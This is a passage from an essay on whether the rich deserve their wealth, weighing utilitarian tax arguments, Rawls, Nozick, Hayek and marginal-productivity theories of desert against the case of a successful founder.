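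Jones says he is not trying to estimate the optimal top rate, and his results vary greatly with γ. The best rate for workers is 57% if γ is 1/8, 40% if it is 1/4, and −43% if it is 1. Growth research hasn't settled which value of γ is closest to the truth. In *Discussion of Chad Jones "Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas"*, Stantcheva (2019) nevertheless called the calibration realistic given what was known, and saw growing evidence that taxes affect innovation.

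Some of that evidence concerns inventors. Jones cites work by Akcigit and colleagues in which the most prolific tenth of inventors respond strongly to taxes, with an e of 0.8 or 0.9, while ordinary inventors hardly respond to top rates, which they are unlikely ever to pay. Bell and colleagues argue that top rates have little effect on who becomes an inventor, because large payoffs are rare and taxing them takes money only from people already so rich that they would hardly miss it. Hall and Woodward's data on start-ups backed by venture capital suggest that such taxes could deter entrepreneurs. Nearly three quarters of the entrepreneurs got nothing when investors cashed out, so a cautious person would value the gamble at little more than zero, and a tax on the winners could be enough to put her off.

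Jones acknowledges that the historical record is awkward for his model. The top income tax rate in the United States was above 90% for much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when growth was unusually fast, and growth slowed as the rate came down. He suggests that heavy government spending on basic research may have offset the high taxes, and that growth might have slowed even more without the tax cuts. Both explanations are possible, but they make it hard to use the record as evidence for his model.

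His argument also applies only to people whose high incomes come from ideas that benefit others. In a letter reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, the economist Robert Solow points out that a large part of the income of the top 1% comes from finance, and much of that from trading profits, which he thinks do little for anyone else. A single top tax rate has to apply both to these traders and to founders whose ideas benefit others.

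A tax on wealth might reward success better than a tax on returns. Suppose two business owners each have $10 million, and one earns 2% on it while the other earns 20%. A 25% tax on their returns takes $50,000 from the first and $500,000 from the second. A 2.75% tax on their wealth raises the same total but takes $275,000 from each, so the more successful owner keeps more of her return. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) describes a model in which such a switch makes people better off by as much as a 7% rise in consumption would, and a later version in which it also encourages innovation. If these models are right, the government can tax the rich heavily and still reward new ideas, though a high return may also come from luck or monopoly.

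### What this gives the rich

If Jones's 9% is correct, the founder should keep nearly all of her income, because workers would be worse off if the government took more. If ideas matter less than he assumes and the right rate is 57%, she has no complaint about losing the difference. The argument counts her well-being as much as anyone else's, and g is small only because an extra dollar does her little good. But g would be just as small for the heir if he had the same income. The formula has no term for having earned the money, so the only reason to tax the founder less than the heir would be how she and people like her would respond to the tax.

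The utilitarian argument therefore defends only as much inequality as incentives require. Mankiw agrees, and counts this against the theory. He writes that a utilitarian would reject a top tax rate of 75% or 91% only if it damaged incentives too much, whereas he thinks such rates would be unjust even if they did no damage, because people should receive what they contribute. He also describes several policies that utilitarianism seems to recommend but hardly anyone supports, to show that most people aren't utilitarians either.

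### Mankiw's objections

If a rich person in Palm Beach should pay taxes to help people in Detroit because a dollar does more good there, then by the same reasoning Americans in general should pay to help people in sub-Saharan Africa. But few Americans would vote for a presidential candidate who proposed to tax the average American a third of their income and send the money to poor countries.

A utilitarian can agree. An American with $60,000 has fifty times as much as someone living on $1,200 a year, the same ratio as between the millionaire and the person with $20,000. The best tax might be well below a third, since Americans would also respond to it and some aid is wasted, but it would be far higher than what the United States now gives. The voters whom Mankiw expects to refuse would have to pay the tax, and residents of Palm Beach may object to paying for Detroit for the same reason.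 Solow, who doesn't argue as a utilitarian, says the reluctance only shows the limits of human solidarity. Mankiw's example shows that many supporters of progressive taxes are not consistent utilitarians, but it is weak evidence that they are right to limit redistribution to their own country.

The second policy is a tax on height. Each extra inch goes with 1% to 2% higher earnings, and people can't change their height to avoid a tax. Height therefore gives the government what Mirrlees's planner lacks, a sign of earning ability that it can tax without discouraging work. Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated the best height tax for white men in the United States. Under it, a man over 6 feet tall who earns $50,000 would pay about $4,500 a year more than a man under 5 feet 10 inches who earns the same.

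Solow agrees that taxing height would be odd, but he doubts that tall people produce more. He thinks it's more likely that height gives them an advantage over others, in which case their extra pay is a rent. A utilitarian could add that people would resent the tax, and that a government that can tax people for their bodies might go on to tax them by race. These are good reasons not to adopt the tax, but they don't explain why it seems unfair to charge a tall nurse more than a short one who does the same work for the same pay.

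Mankiw's most serious objection is that a utilitarian planner who could see people's ability would give the surgeon and the nurse the same amount to spend, but make the surgeon work longer hours because each of her hours produces more. She would end up worse off than the nurse because she is more productive. A utilitarian can reply that no government could know so much, and that one with the power to assign working hours would soon abuse it, but the objection is to what the theory counts as ideal. Even people who think that talent deserves no reward may find it hard to accept penalizing it, and if the surgeon deserves anything for her longer hours, this arrangement instead leaves her worse off for working them.

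Mankiw's last example, about kidneys, is aimed at a different argument for redistribution, associated with Rawls. On this argument, people who had to choose the rules of their society before knowing whether they would be rich or poor would want insurance against being born poor, which taxes and benefits provide. Mankiw replies that they would also want insurance against kidney failure, and would agree that anyone with two healthy kidneys could be made to give one up. Most people think that a right to one's own organs rules this out. He asks why a right to the fruits of one's labour shouldn't also rule out redistribution.

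The example is a problem for utilitarians too, since a patient who gets a working kidney usually gains much more than a healthy donor loses. They can reply that compulsory surgery would cause fear, and that there are less frightening ways of finding kidneys, such as paying volunteers. As with the height tax, their objection to compulsory surgery then depends on its side effects. Solow gives a simpler answer. Most people regard kidneys as less interchangeable than bank accounts, and he asks whether a refusal to redistribute spare kidneys really means that we shouldn't redistribute "some spare cash". Someone who isn't a utilitarian can accept an absolute right to both kidneys and still support a high top tax rate. The comparison counts against taxes only if the founder's income belongs to her as firmly as her kidneys do. But her income, unlike her kidneys, came to her through contracts, company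 law and property rights, so how firmly it belongs to her depends partly on what those rules can justify.

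## Holding wealth under the rules without deserving it

A lottery winner owns his money entirely because of rules. The organisers promised the jackpot to whoever held the winning number, he held it, and they would wrong him if they refused to pay. But he did nothing that the losers didn't also do, so nothing about him makes it fitting that he has the money rather than them.

Sanchez (2011), in *Desert vs. Entitlement*, argues that most political debates would go better if people stopped debating desert and asked only what everyone is entitled to. He mentions bloggers who wrote for the Huffington Post without pay and then wanted a share of its profits. We could argue forever about what they deserved, but he thinks their agreement to write for nothing more or less settles what they were entitled to.

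On the entitlement reading, "the rich deserve their wealth" means only that they have a right to it under the rules, as a lottery winner has a right to the prize. This is easier to defend because nobody needs to judge their characters or their effort. A founder who sold her product to willing buyers has a right to her fortune, and so does an heir whose parent left a valid will.

This reading is weak when somebody proposes to change the rules. One of Sanchez's readers gave the example of farm subsidies. Farmers are entitled to a subsidy for as long as the law grants it, but that is no reason to keep the law. Sanchez himself says that legal entitlement is irrelevant to a debate about what the law should be. If a legislature is considering a 73% tax on top incomes, the founder can't object that the law lets her keep more, because the legislature is deciding whether to change that law. She needs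 an account of which rules are just. Three twentieth-century theories offer one without relying on desert or utilitarianism.

### Rawls and legitimate expectations

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls compares a just economy to a fair game. If the rules are fair and the players follow them, the result is fair, whoever wins. Similarly, people who do what just institutions encourage acquire *legitimate expectations*, claims to whatever the rules promise them. If the nurse trained for years because hospitals offered $80,000, she has a right to the $80,000.

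Rawls holds that institutions are just if they satisfy two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote and freedom of speech. The second allows economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Philosophers call this last requirement the *difference principle*. Liberty takes priority over fair opportunity, and fair opportunity over the difference principle, so a government may not take away anyone's vote to make the poor richer.

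Suppose a country can choose between three sets of rules, which would produce these yearly incomes after taxes and benefits:

| | Cleaner | Nurse | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules A | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Rules B | $40,000 | $60,000 | $2 million |
| Rules C | $38,000 | $90,000 | $10 million |

If cleaners are the least advantaged group, the difference principle selects Rules B. Compared with Rules B, Rules A would leave them $10,000 poorer for the sake of equality, and Rules C would leave them $2,000 poorer for the sake of people who already have more. A utilitarian would choose Rules C if there were about as many nurses as cleaners, since each nurse would gain far more than each cleaner would lose.

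How much inequality the principle allows depends on how people respond to rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* notes that the principle would require equal incomes if higher pay had no effect on anyone's work, and that people disagree about how far from equality it leads in practice. The principle sets g at zero in the formula for the top tax rate, because an extra dollar for the founder counts only if it helps the worst off. With a response of 0.25, the top rate is again 73%, which leaves the founder a little over $16 million. If Jones is right about ideas, the best rate for the poorest could be much lower, though probably not as low as the 9% he finds best for workers in general, since the poorest gain more from what the tax pays for.

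Rawls expected fair opportunity to narrow income gaps. If anyone with the ability could train as a surgeon, there would be more surgeons and each would earn less. His first principle also limits fortunes, because very large differences in wealth may make it practically impossible for poor people to win political office.

Desert plays no part in this. Rawls observes that the market value of a worker's contribution depends on how many other people offer the same skill and on what buyers want, but her moral worth depends on neither. A singer whose voice fails will earn less, but he is no worse a person. Rawls also imagines a society whose members all have an equally strong sense of justice, and therefore equal moral worth. Their incomes would still differ, because higher pay covers the cost of training and draws people to where others need them. He thought that organising a society to reward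 moral desert would be like having the institution of property "in order to punish thieves". Theft is wrong only because rules about ownership already exist, and those rules have some other purpose.

Miller objects that this is mostly an argument against rewarding virtue, and hardly anyone outside philosophy expects wages to do that. For example, someone who hears Rawls's singer perform badly may think he deserves a smaller fee without thinking less of his character.

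*Rawls against desert* (Bertram, 2004) attributes two further objections to Rawls. The first is that people reasonably disagree about what makes someone deserving, so a society can't agree on a public standard. The second is that even if it could, nobody could design an economy that followed the standard. People also disagree about the difference principle, so disagreement alone can't exclude desert. The second objection is more serious, and it affects defenders of the free market just as much. Bertram asks whether Warren Buffett is more deserving than the firefighters of September 11, and doubts that even Buffett thinks so.

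### Miller on Rawls's substitute

Rawls kept the traditional phrase that justice gives each person his due, but took it to mean that people get what they are entitled to under just rules. Miller sees one advantage in this over Sidgwick's substitute for desert, which is that a person's claim depends on whether she has met the conditions of a rule and not on the future effects of paying her.

But the conditions need not resemble anything we would ordinarily call desert. Rawls would allow inheritance, within limits, to encourage saving, so heirs in a Rawlsian society become entitled to wealth they don't deserve. Miller's other example is a rule that raises everyone's pay by 20% at the age of 60, perhaps to keep older people in work. In a later book, Rawls wrote that entitlement presupposes "a deliberate effort of will", but turning 60 requires no such effort. Rawls's substitute for desert, like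 Sidgwick's, would also pay people with a vocation less than it pays equally useful colleagues who work only for the money.

I think Miller is right that entitlement under just rules is a poor account of what "desert" means. An heir may still have a right to his inheritance under Rawls's theory, but the theory doesn't show that the rich deserve their wealth in the ordinary sense.

Miller also suggests that desert could help a society choose its rules. A legislature can see that monopolies overpay their owners, or that discrimination keeps people out of jobs they deserve, without calculating what each person deserves. If Miller is right, the founder could object on grounds of desert to a tax that satisfies Rawls's principles, and a nurse could object to a pay scale that took advantage of her devotion.

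### Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain

Nozick would refuse to choose between the three sets of rules in the table, because the figures don't show how anyone came by the money. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that whether a distribution is just depends on its history. People can justly acquire things that nobody owned, and they can justly receive things from their owners by sale, gift or bequest. He added a principle of rectification for correcting past violations of these rules. A person who got her holdings in these ways is entitled to them, whether or not she deserves them.

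Nozick's best-known argument is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution the reader considers just, such as equal shares for everyone. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, and in one season a million people come to see him play. He is now $250,000 richer, and the distribution has changed. But the fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to give them to him, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick asked how the new distribution could be unjust if the old one was just. To keep shares equal, or in line with merit or any other pattern, a government would have to keep forbidding or reversing such choices.

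The argument doesn't depend on Chamberlain's skill or training. It would work equally well if the fans gave him their quarters because they liked his name. The founder's million buyers, who paid her $100 each, are in the same position as the fans.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, replied that Chamberlain's wealth could give him power over people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born. The example also assumes that the original shares came with a right to transfer them untaxed. If the just starting distribution had included a tax on high incomes, the fans would have known that part of each quarter would go to the government, and collecting the tax would not undo anything they had chosen.

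Nozick therefore needs to show that people can acquire full, untaxable ownership in the first place. John Locke had said that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick doubted this, and asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. He relied instead on the condition that acquiring something must not leave others worse off than if it had remained free for all to use. This condition is weak because almost any system of private property leaves people better off than they would be if nothing were owned.

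Nozick's theory sets no limit on the size of a fortune that was justly acquired and transferred. It protects an heir's claim as strongly as a founder's, and perhaps more strongly. *Death and Taxes* (Fleischer, 2023) describes a conventional view that some libertarian theories justify taxing income but none justify taxing inheritances. Under Nozick's theory, however, even a modest holding may be unjust if there was an injustice in its history. Nozick accepted that past injustices might be serious enough to require a larger state for a time. We can't use his theory to judge whether a particular rich family is entitled to its land until we know how the family and all the previous owners got it.

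*A Dilemma for Libertarianism* (2024) argues against him that the same principles could give the state property rights of its own. Suppose the first owner of a valley sells it as farms but keeps a permanent right to 30% of every harvest. The farmers can't call it theft when they have to pay. If a state holds a similar right over the assets in its territory, taxes don't interfere with anyone's property. A libertarian will answer that states got their powers by conquest. But many private titles to land also began with conquest, and if long possession can make those titles good, it is hard to see why it can't make the state's title good too.

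### Who owns pre-tax income

*Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?* (Huemer, 2017) presents a simpler argument against redistribution. If an ordinary person forced the wealthy to hand over money for the poor, this would seem to violate their property rights, so we should ask why the state may do it. Matt Zwolinski, another libertarian, had answered an earlier version in *On Safety Nets, Political Authority, and Henry George* (Cato Unbound, 2014), where he pointed out that the argument works only if the taxpayers already have a legitimate property right in the money.

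Murphy and Nagel (2002) argue in *The Myth of Ownership* that laws and conventions create property rights, and that the tax system is a central part of those laws. So the founder did not first own $60 million and then have the government take some of it. She could not have made $60 million without courts, company law and patents, and no government could provide these without taxes. The $60 million is a number the tax office uses to work out what she owns. Murphy and Nagel conclude that pre-tax income has no moral significance of its own, and that we should ask whether the whole system of property, taxes and public spending is just. In *Taxes, Property, Justice*, Murphy adds that it makes no sense to ask whether a flat or progressive tax, considered by itself, is just.

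A libertarian review from the Mises Institute replies with an analogy. Suppose a government bans advocacy of libertarian property rights and tells those who protest that free speech is a legal category, so nobody has more of it than the law grants. We would reject this argument because people have moral rights that the law ought to respect. The reviewer thinks opponents of taxation can say the same about property.

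The reply succeeds against one version of the argument. If a government passed a law confiscating the nurse's house because of her religion, it would wrong her, even though property law created her title to the house. But the analogy doesn't show that anyone has a moral right to pre-tax income in particular, because people could speak before laws about speech existed, whereas the founder's shares could not exist without company law.

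*On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* reaches Murphy and Nagel's conclusion by a different argument. It grants that people have a right to the fruits of their labour, but argues that we can't say what those fruits are without norms for fair bargaining and pricing. The founder can charge $100 partly because a patent keeps competitors away, and her profit depends on whether her employees may strike. If the patent had expired sooner, or if the employees had had more bargaining power, she might have made $20 million from the same work. Her right to the fruits of her labour doesn't settle whether she is entitled to that sum or to the one she actually made.

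In a draft that Econlib (2014) quotes, Huemer distinguishes the extreme view that property rights owe nothing to law or convention from the view that they depend on law in every detail. Neither view seems right, and I find the middle position in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* more convincing. It holds that taxes can be part of a society's property conventions, so taxation as such takes nothing that people have a moral right to. But those conventions have a moral purpose, which sets some standards for what owners should be able to keep, and excessive taxes violate those standards.

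On this view, the founder can still object to a 73% tax, but she can't just say that the money was hers before the government took it. She has to argue that a fair system would let her keep more, perhaps because high taxes restrict her freedom or discourage useful work, or because she deserves more. Murphy and Nagel's argument doesn't rule out any of these reasons. Once a fair system is in force, she has a genuine claim to whatever it leaves her.

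### Hayek on merit and value

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), defended free markets but denied that they reward merit. He used "merit" to mean whatever makes conduct praiseworthy, chiefly effort and self-denial, and "value" to mean the benefit to other people. A fine voice has value even if its owner did nothing to get it. Buyers in a market pay for value, so a useful invention earns the same whether its inventor stumbled on it while pursuing a hobby or sacrificed years to it.

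Hayek thought paying for merit was impossible on any large scale. To judge the merit of an achievement, we would have to know what the person knew, what she was capable of, and how hard she found it. But we leave people free to make their own decisions largely because nobody else has this knowledge.

Hayek also thought that rewarding people according to merit would be undesirable. If two mechanics repaired the same fault equally well, the one who found it harder would have to receive more. People would no longer learn from prices which results were worth the effort, and would need some authority to tell them. In research and other risky ventures, many people try equally hard and only a few succeed. If everyone who honestly tried got a share of the prize, somebody would have to decide who was allowed to try. Hayek wrote that we want people to be as useful as they can while suffering and giving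 up as little as they can, which on his definition means that we want them to have as little merit as possible. But he accepted that managers may pay their staff according to merit, provided that many organisations compete and no single scale applies to everyone.

Hayek set no upper limit on inequality. He held that when people are free to follow their own plans, it is meaningless to ask whether the resulting distribution of incomes is just. In his view, justice requires only that government provide the conditions it controls equally to everyone. In other works he supported a minimum income for people who could not earn one in the market. He didn't claim that high incomes are always necessary, and mentioned a pianist who said he would perform even if he had to pay to do it. Most of such a pianist's fee is economic rent, since he would perform for less.

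The argument about knowledge is strong against a committee that sets everyone's pay according to merit, but much weaker against a progressive tax, since the tax office needs to know only how much the founder earned. And even if nobody chose each person's income, someone may still be responsible for the overall distribution. A legislature that abolishes inheritance tax, for example, can foresee that large fortunes will stay in the same families. Hayek was not a utilitarian, but much of his defence of the founder's fortune would fail if leaving people free to use what they know brought only small benefits.

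Hayek thought it would be cruel to pretend that markets reward merit. Life would be much harder for the unsuccessful if everyone believed that high incomes proved merit and low incomes proved a lack of it than if people admitted that income and merit had no necessary connection. In a passage from *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, reprinted in Glasner's *Wherein Hayek Agrees with DeLong that Just Because You’re Rich*, he argued that people work harder if they believe that success depends on them, and that the public may tolerate large inequalities only if it thinks them deserved. But the belief is partly false, and it provokes able people who have failed. Hayek called it "a real dilemma" how far to encourage it in the young.

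Someone who thinks the founder deserves her fortune could accept nearly all of this and still disagree with Hayek about what makes people deserving. He equated merit with effort and sacrifice, but he also wrote that in ordinary dealings we feel we do justice when we "recompense value rendered with equal value". If that feeling is correct, the founder may deserve her money for what her product was worth to its buyers, even if the idea came to her easily.

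## Deserving wealth by contribution

The feeling Hayek described, that we do justice when we repay value with equal value, lies behind the best-known economic argument that the rich deserve their incomes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve income in proportion to what they contribute to production.
2. A worker's contribution is her marginal product, the output that would disappear if she withdrew her labour.
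3. Competitive markets pay workers their marginal product.
4. Therefore, people deserve the incomes they receive in competitive markets.

A defender who applies this to actual fortunes must also claim that real markets are close enough to competitive ones. If they are, the founder deserves her income because of what she has done, even if she would have done the same for less.

The third premise is standard economics. Suppose an extra picker would add $25 a day to the value of an orchard's harvest, and pickers earn $20 a day. An owner who hires one more gains $5, so owners compete for pickers until the wage reaches $25. No owner will pay more, because the last picker would then cost more than she brings in.

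### From Clark to Mankiw

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark gave the argument its classic form. He held that free competition, unless obstructed, "assigns to every one what he has specifically produced". Henry George, who wanted the state to tax away the rent of land, had claimed that wages depend on what a man can produce on land so poor that no one would pay rent for it. This led Clark to look for a way to separate what labour produces in any industry from what land and capital produce. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *John Bates Clark*, he compares the last workers an employer hires to the last bushels of a wheat crop. The marginal bushel sets the price of the whole crop, and the product of the marginal workers sets every worker's wage.

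Clark believed that society's right to exist in its present form depended on people getting what they create, though he left open whether such a rule is "in the highest sense just". Fiorito and Vatiero's *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics." A Note* shows that economists of almost every school rejected the moral conclusion, including several of Clark's admirers. Thomas Nixon Carver objected in 1901 that even if land produces part of the harvest, the landlord does not. A socialist could accept Clark's economics and still want the state to collect the income from land and machines. This objection matters less for wages, because a worker's labour is her own activity, unlike the fertility of a landlord's field.

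Mankiw revived the argument in 2010 as the "Just Deserts Theory". On this theory, someone who contributes more should have a higher income because it is "rightfully his", and not only as an incentive. Mankiw later illustrated it with a society in which everyone happens to earn the same until an entrepreneur invents a product that everyone buys for $100. Each buyer is better off, or she would not have bought it, but the entrepreneur is now much richer than everyone else. Mankiw asks whether the government should do anything about this. He observes that few people resent the millions J. K. Rowling earned from her books, while many resent the bonus of a banker whose firm survived on a government bailout. He attributes this resentment to a belief that the banker took out more than he put in.

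The entrepreneur doesn't fit the argument very well, because the third premise applies only to competitive markets and she is the only seller of her product. Mankiw can reply that her buyers gain more than the $100 they pay, so she still receives less than she contributes. But that reply needs separate evidence of how much her product is worth to other people.

The theory still permits several kinds of taxation and public spending. Mankiw would tax polluters, who receive more than they contribute, and subsidise basic research, whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it. He would also charge people for public services according to how much they benefit, which could justify progressive tax rates because the rich have more property for courts and police to protect. He defends payments to the poor by arguing that most people dislike poverty but would rather someone else paid to relieve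 it.

That last point has the uncomfortable implication that if someone is too disabled to work, her income depends on how much other people mind her being poor. The economist Frank Knight objected that rewarding productivity conflicts with modern societies' acceptance that entirely helpless people have a claim to a tolerable life. Mankiw could recognise such a claim as a separate duty based on need, but then a person's contribution alone would not settle how much tax she should pay.

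### Dividing what people produce together

The second premise is hard to apply to teamwork. Suppose a singer and a pianist together earn $100 a night at a restaurant that would not hire either of them alone. If either stays at home, they lose the whole $100, so each has a marginal product of $100. Their marginal products add up to $200, but there is only $100 to share. The first premise might still justify paying them $50 each, since their contributions are equal. But then neither receives her marginal product, so the third premise is false in their case.

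Now suppose a second pianist, just as good, moves to town. The singer can perform with either, so nobody would lose anything if one of the pianists left. Each pianist's marginal product is now zero, while the singer's is still $100. The first pianist still plays just as well, but according to the second premise he contributes nothing.

Mankiw has another argument for competitive incomes, based on people's freedom to leave a society and trade among themselves. A distribution of income is stable only if no group could do better by leaving. The economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, as the number of traders grows, only competitive outcomes remain stable. With one singer and one pianist, however, any split of their earnings is stable, whether $99 to $1 or equal, because neither can earn anything alone. With two pianists, the singer gets everything if the pianists have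 no better use for their evenings, because whichever of them is out of work will offer to play for less. The freedom to leave therefore rewards bargaining power. *Just Deserts?*, a critique of Mankiw, argues that differences in bargaining power based on citizenship, class, race and gender have a large and unfair influence on pay.

In larger groups, a worker's marginal product can change without any change in her work. Suppose *n* pickers in an orchard harvest fruit worth 100√n dollars a day. The marginal product of labour is the rate at which this value rises with *n*, which is 50/√n.

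| Pickers | Harvest | Harvest per picker | Marginal product | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $200 | $50 | $25 | $100 |
| 25 | $500 | $20 | $10 | $250 |

(Removing one whole picker costs about $26.80 in the first case and $10.10 in the second, slightly more than the marginal product.) Each picker earns 60% less when there are 25 pickers instead of four, although nobody works differently.

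Clark's theory credits the rest of the harvest to the orchard. This remainder equals the orchard's marginal product if doubling both the trees and the pickers would double the harvest. The orchard's marginal product is then $100 with four pickers and $250 with 25, so wages and rent together equal the value of the whole harvest. Without that condition, the accounts may not balance, as with the singer and the first pianist. In a 1982 essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), the economist Amartya Sen says that marginal accounting is consistent "only under some special assumptions".

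Sen's main objection is that even consistent accounts do not show who produced what. If one of the four pickers leaves, the harvest falls by about $27. If all four leave, it falls by $200, twice what they earn together. Sen agrees that marginal product is useful for decisions such as whether to hire another picker, but it does not follow that the four pickers produced $100 of fruit and the trees produced the other $100.

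Clark's son, John Maurice Clark, had defended the theory against an earlier version of this objection. He wrote that if output falls when one factor is withdrawn, the loss is surely due to that factor's absence and not to the continued presence of the others. He was right about the loss, but the restaurant's $100 disappears if either the singer or the pianist is absent, so knowing what causes each loss doesn't tell us how to divide the money.

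Allyn Young, who wrote the chapters on distribution in a well-known 1908 textbook, raised another difficulty. Suppose the orchard employs 25 pickers at $10, and a new law raises the wage to $12.50. The owner will dismiss nine of them, because with 16 pickers the marginal product is $12.50. Pay equals marginal product both before and after the law. If marginal product is contribution, the law has raised each remaining picker's contribution by a quarter. Young made the same point with a 50% wage increase, and concluded that the tendency of pay to equal product does nothing to justify the existing economic order.

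### Market price as a measure of worth

Marginal product is an amount of money, so it depends on what buyers will pay. Sidgwick thought it absurd to say that a monopolist deserves more for supplying less, and he gave several other reasons to doubt that price measures what a service is worth. It would be unfair to demand half the wealth of Croesus, the proverbially rich king, for saving him from drowning when nobody else is near. A geologist who finds signs of a valuable mine may buy the land at market price from an owner who knows nothing about it, but the owner does not get what the land is worth. Scientific discoveries often have no price because nobody can predict which inventions they will lead to.

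A defender of markets can answer most of these criticisms. Croesus would pay very little if ten strong swimmers were competing to save him, and a subsidy can reward the scientist. Miller points out that some of Sidgwick's criticisms concern failures of competition, so they aren't objections to what people would receive in an ideal market.

But two of Sidgwick's objections also apply to ideal markets. A service becomes cheaper when more people offer it, as happened to the pickers, and it seems wrong that a person's desert should fall because of what others do. People also earn more for a service when their customers are rich. Sen similarly points out that an Indian barber may cut hair at least as well as a British one but will earn much less.

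Sen's essay was a review of a book by the economist P. T. Bauer, who replied in The New York Review of Books that the example does not show that anyone extracts income from Indian barbers. He argued that a country's general level of incomes reflects its people's aptitudes and motivations and its governments' policies. This may help to explain the difference in pay, but a desert base has to be a fact about the person, so his neighbours' aptitudes cannot make a barber deserve higher pay.

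If we measure contributions by how much they benefit people, market prices exaggerate what people contribute when they serve the rich. An extra dollar does so little good for the rich that a millionaire who pays $100 for a haircut shows only that it is worth giving up things that matter fairly little to her. So the British barber doesn't necessarily contribute more just because his customers value a haircut at more pounds.

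Knight and his contemporaries added that buyers will pay for things with little or no real value. Even a trivial performance can be expensive if only one person can give it. Herbert Davenport observed that an employer may profit from adulterated goods, lying advertisements or even murder, so the workers who carry these out are productive in market terms. The younger Clark proposed adding a "theory of parasites" to cover such cases, and Mankiw's taxes on harmful activities have the same purpose. These proposals address income from harming others, but they do not explain why pay should depend on the customer's wealth.

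### From contribution to reward

Baumann (2014) argues in *Defending the One Percent?* that even if we agreed on what counts as a contribution, Mankiw's argument would still lack three things. The first is a set of criteria for judging how important a contribution is. If executives launch a product that creates jobs and damages the environment, people will disagree about how much weight each effect should have, and economics cannot settle the disagreement. The second is a way to measure importance, at least roughly. The third is a function that tells us how much money a contribution of a given importance deserves.

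The measurement problem is probably the least serious. We can judge that a good nurse deserves more than a careless one without measuring either contribution exactly. The younger Clark argued similarly when he defended his father's theory again, decades after first doing so. He admitted that productivity doesn't settle every ethical question, but thought that if two people have equal abilities or property, the one who provides twice the useful service has a claim to twice the reward. He thought we are only ever likely to have "limited and partial" principles.

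The missing function matters more for the founder, because her case depends on the size of her reward. In the figures Baumann cites for 2009, registered nurses in the United States earned $66,530 on average, and the top 1% averaged $1,219,700, about 18 times as much. He doubts that a nurse's work is only an eighteenth as important. Even if it were, it would not follow that someone in the top 1% deserves 18 times the pay. A professor who thinks one essay is ten times as good as another does not give it ten times the mark. Someone might hold that desert rises with contribution but more slowly, so that the founder deserves several times what the nurse does rather than a thousand times.

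The simplest answer is that people deserve rewards equal in value to their contributions. If we measure contributions in money, we can calculate exactly how much to pay them. But this assumes that money measures what matters about a contribution, which the haircut example casts doubt on.

### Inherited knowledge

Baumann borrows a question from a poem by Bertolt Brecht, who asked whether Caesar beat the Gauls without even a cook with him. Many of the people who helped the founder died long before she was born. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argued in *Unjust Deserts* (2008) that most of what anyone produces today comes from knowledge left by earlier generations. In 2000, the economist Herbert Simon compared incomes in rich and poor countries and suggested that about 90% of income in the rich ones is due to what he called social capital, which includes shared knowledge and institutions.

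*Amateur Political Philosophy*, a reply to Mankiw by the technology think tank ITIF, points out that private fortunes depend on publicly funded research as well as laws. Smartphones, for example, use GPS, which the government created. Mankiw had argued that we should value public infrastructure at the margin, as we do other inputs. He accepted that the rich would be much worse off in lawless anarchy, but said this doesn't tell us what a little more or less government is worth to them. The top 1% already paid about a third of their income in taxes, and he asked why that wasn't enough. ITIF answers that nobody can put a value on the public's contribution.

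The 90% figure is open to the same objection as marginal product. The founder would lose almost all her income without society's knowledge and institutions, but the knowledge would also produce nothing if everyone stopped working. So we can't give knowledge 90% of the credit on this basis, just as we can't give the singer all of it. A defender of the founder can also point out that the nurse inherited the same scientific knowledge and institutions, so this inheritance can't explain why the founder created a new product and the nurse did not.

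But inherited knowledge does affect how much an idea is worth. Two centuries ago, the founder might have had an equally clever idea and sold the product to only a few hundred people in her own town. She can reasonably claim credit for the idea, but much less for the existence of factories, payment systems and a million customers. Nobody else alive today deserves that credit either, so if part of her income comes from what dead people achieved, the state needs some other reason to distribute it to the living, such as need or equality.

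### How much innovators keep

The founder's defenders can reply that she makes up for her inheritance by passing most of the value of her own idea on to others. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value created by new technology between 1948 and 2001. By his estimate, they captured about 7% at first, and their profits then shrank by about a fifth each year. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found in 2013 that corporate research benefits society at least twice as much as it benefits the firm that pays for it. Their figure concerns the return on research spending, so it is not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, but it also suggests that much of the value of innovation goes to others.

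If the founder kept the same share as Nordhaus's average innovator, her $60 million would correspond to about $2.7 billion of total value. Nordhaus's estimate is the best evidence for Mankiw's claim that inventors take less than they contribute. But it may also count against basing desert on contribution, because if people deserved everything they contributed, the founder would deserve the whole $2.7 billion and her customers would deserve none of the benefit from her product.

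The comparison is also flawed because Nordhaus measures the value of innovations, whereas the second premise concerns what would be missing without a particular person. Suppose the founder's product creates $100 million of value a year for twenty years, or $2 billion in total, and she keeps 3%, or $60 million. If a rival would have launched something equally good a year later, her marginal contribution is only the first year's $100 million, and she keeps 60% of it. If the rival was six months behind, she contributed $50 million, which is less than she received. Inventors do sometimes race this closely, as when Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

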